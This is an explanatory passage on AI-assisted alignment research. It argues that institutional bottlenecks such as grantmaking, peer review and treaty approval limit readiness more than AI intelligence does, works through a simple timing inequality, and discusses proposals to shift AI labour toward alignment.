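*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the reasoning behind the critical period. Forecasts that most alignment work will happen within 6 to 12 months assume that the AI's ability limits the research. If so, alignment research would become more productive as AI became more dangerous. The paper calls this reasoning a critical error. It argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are a bigger obstacle than a lack of intelligence.

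A cleverer model doesn't by itself remove such barriers in grantmaking or peer review. At Coefficient Giving, a junior employee would usually find a project and persuade a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. Cotra pointed out that nobody would trust a junior employee to commit a billion dollars this way, so a funder that wanted to spend that much at short notice would need a different process. *An alignment journal coming soon* says that peer reviewers have too little incentive to do the work, that some kinds of alignment research lack suitable reviewers, and that existing journals and conferences are slow to change.

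But AI may speed up institutions too. It could review papers, assess grant applications and help negotiators look for a compromise. Carlsmith wants to use AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to deal with alignment, and Cotra imagines a funder's AI team growing from 45 people to the equivalent of 1,000. If AI makes institutions k times as fast, the readiness condition becomes

A/a + d/k ≤ T/c

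With A = 4, T = 5 and d = 0.5, a tenfold uplift to both kinds of research is safe if institutions become at least five times as fast. At a hundredfold uplift, they have to become 50 times as fast.

A fivefold uplift seems possible for reading, drafting and routine checks, but is much harder where the delay comes from people deciding whether to trust one another. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to agree to it, and writing the report faster would not shorten a safety test that has to run for three months. AI may also be worse at running institutions than at doing research. Cotra worries that it could become excellent at mathematics while still making terrible mistakes in grantmaking, partly because its training data contain few examples of such work. So the reply only partly answers the objection, and the slowest institutions need to change before a large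 uplift arrives.

Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security disagreed about whether automated alignment research is "a plan or a prediction". In their memos, some treated it as a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. An alignment researcher had similarly said years earlier that using AI to align later AI was mostly a description of what would happen anyway, and that the useful question was which alignment work would help most once that happened. Cotra also calls AI's help with defence a prediction, but one that people should take into account when planning.

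AI speeding up alignment research won't be enough to make alignment ready in time, since AI will speed up capabilities research as well. A plan has to shift the balance towards alignment, for example by committing a company to move half of its AI labour to alignment once AI leads most of its research. Rivals might refuse to follow, and an agreement to do the same could break antitrust law. A government could require the shift instead, but Cotra doubts that regulators yet have the technical expertise to judge what counts as safety research.
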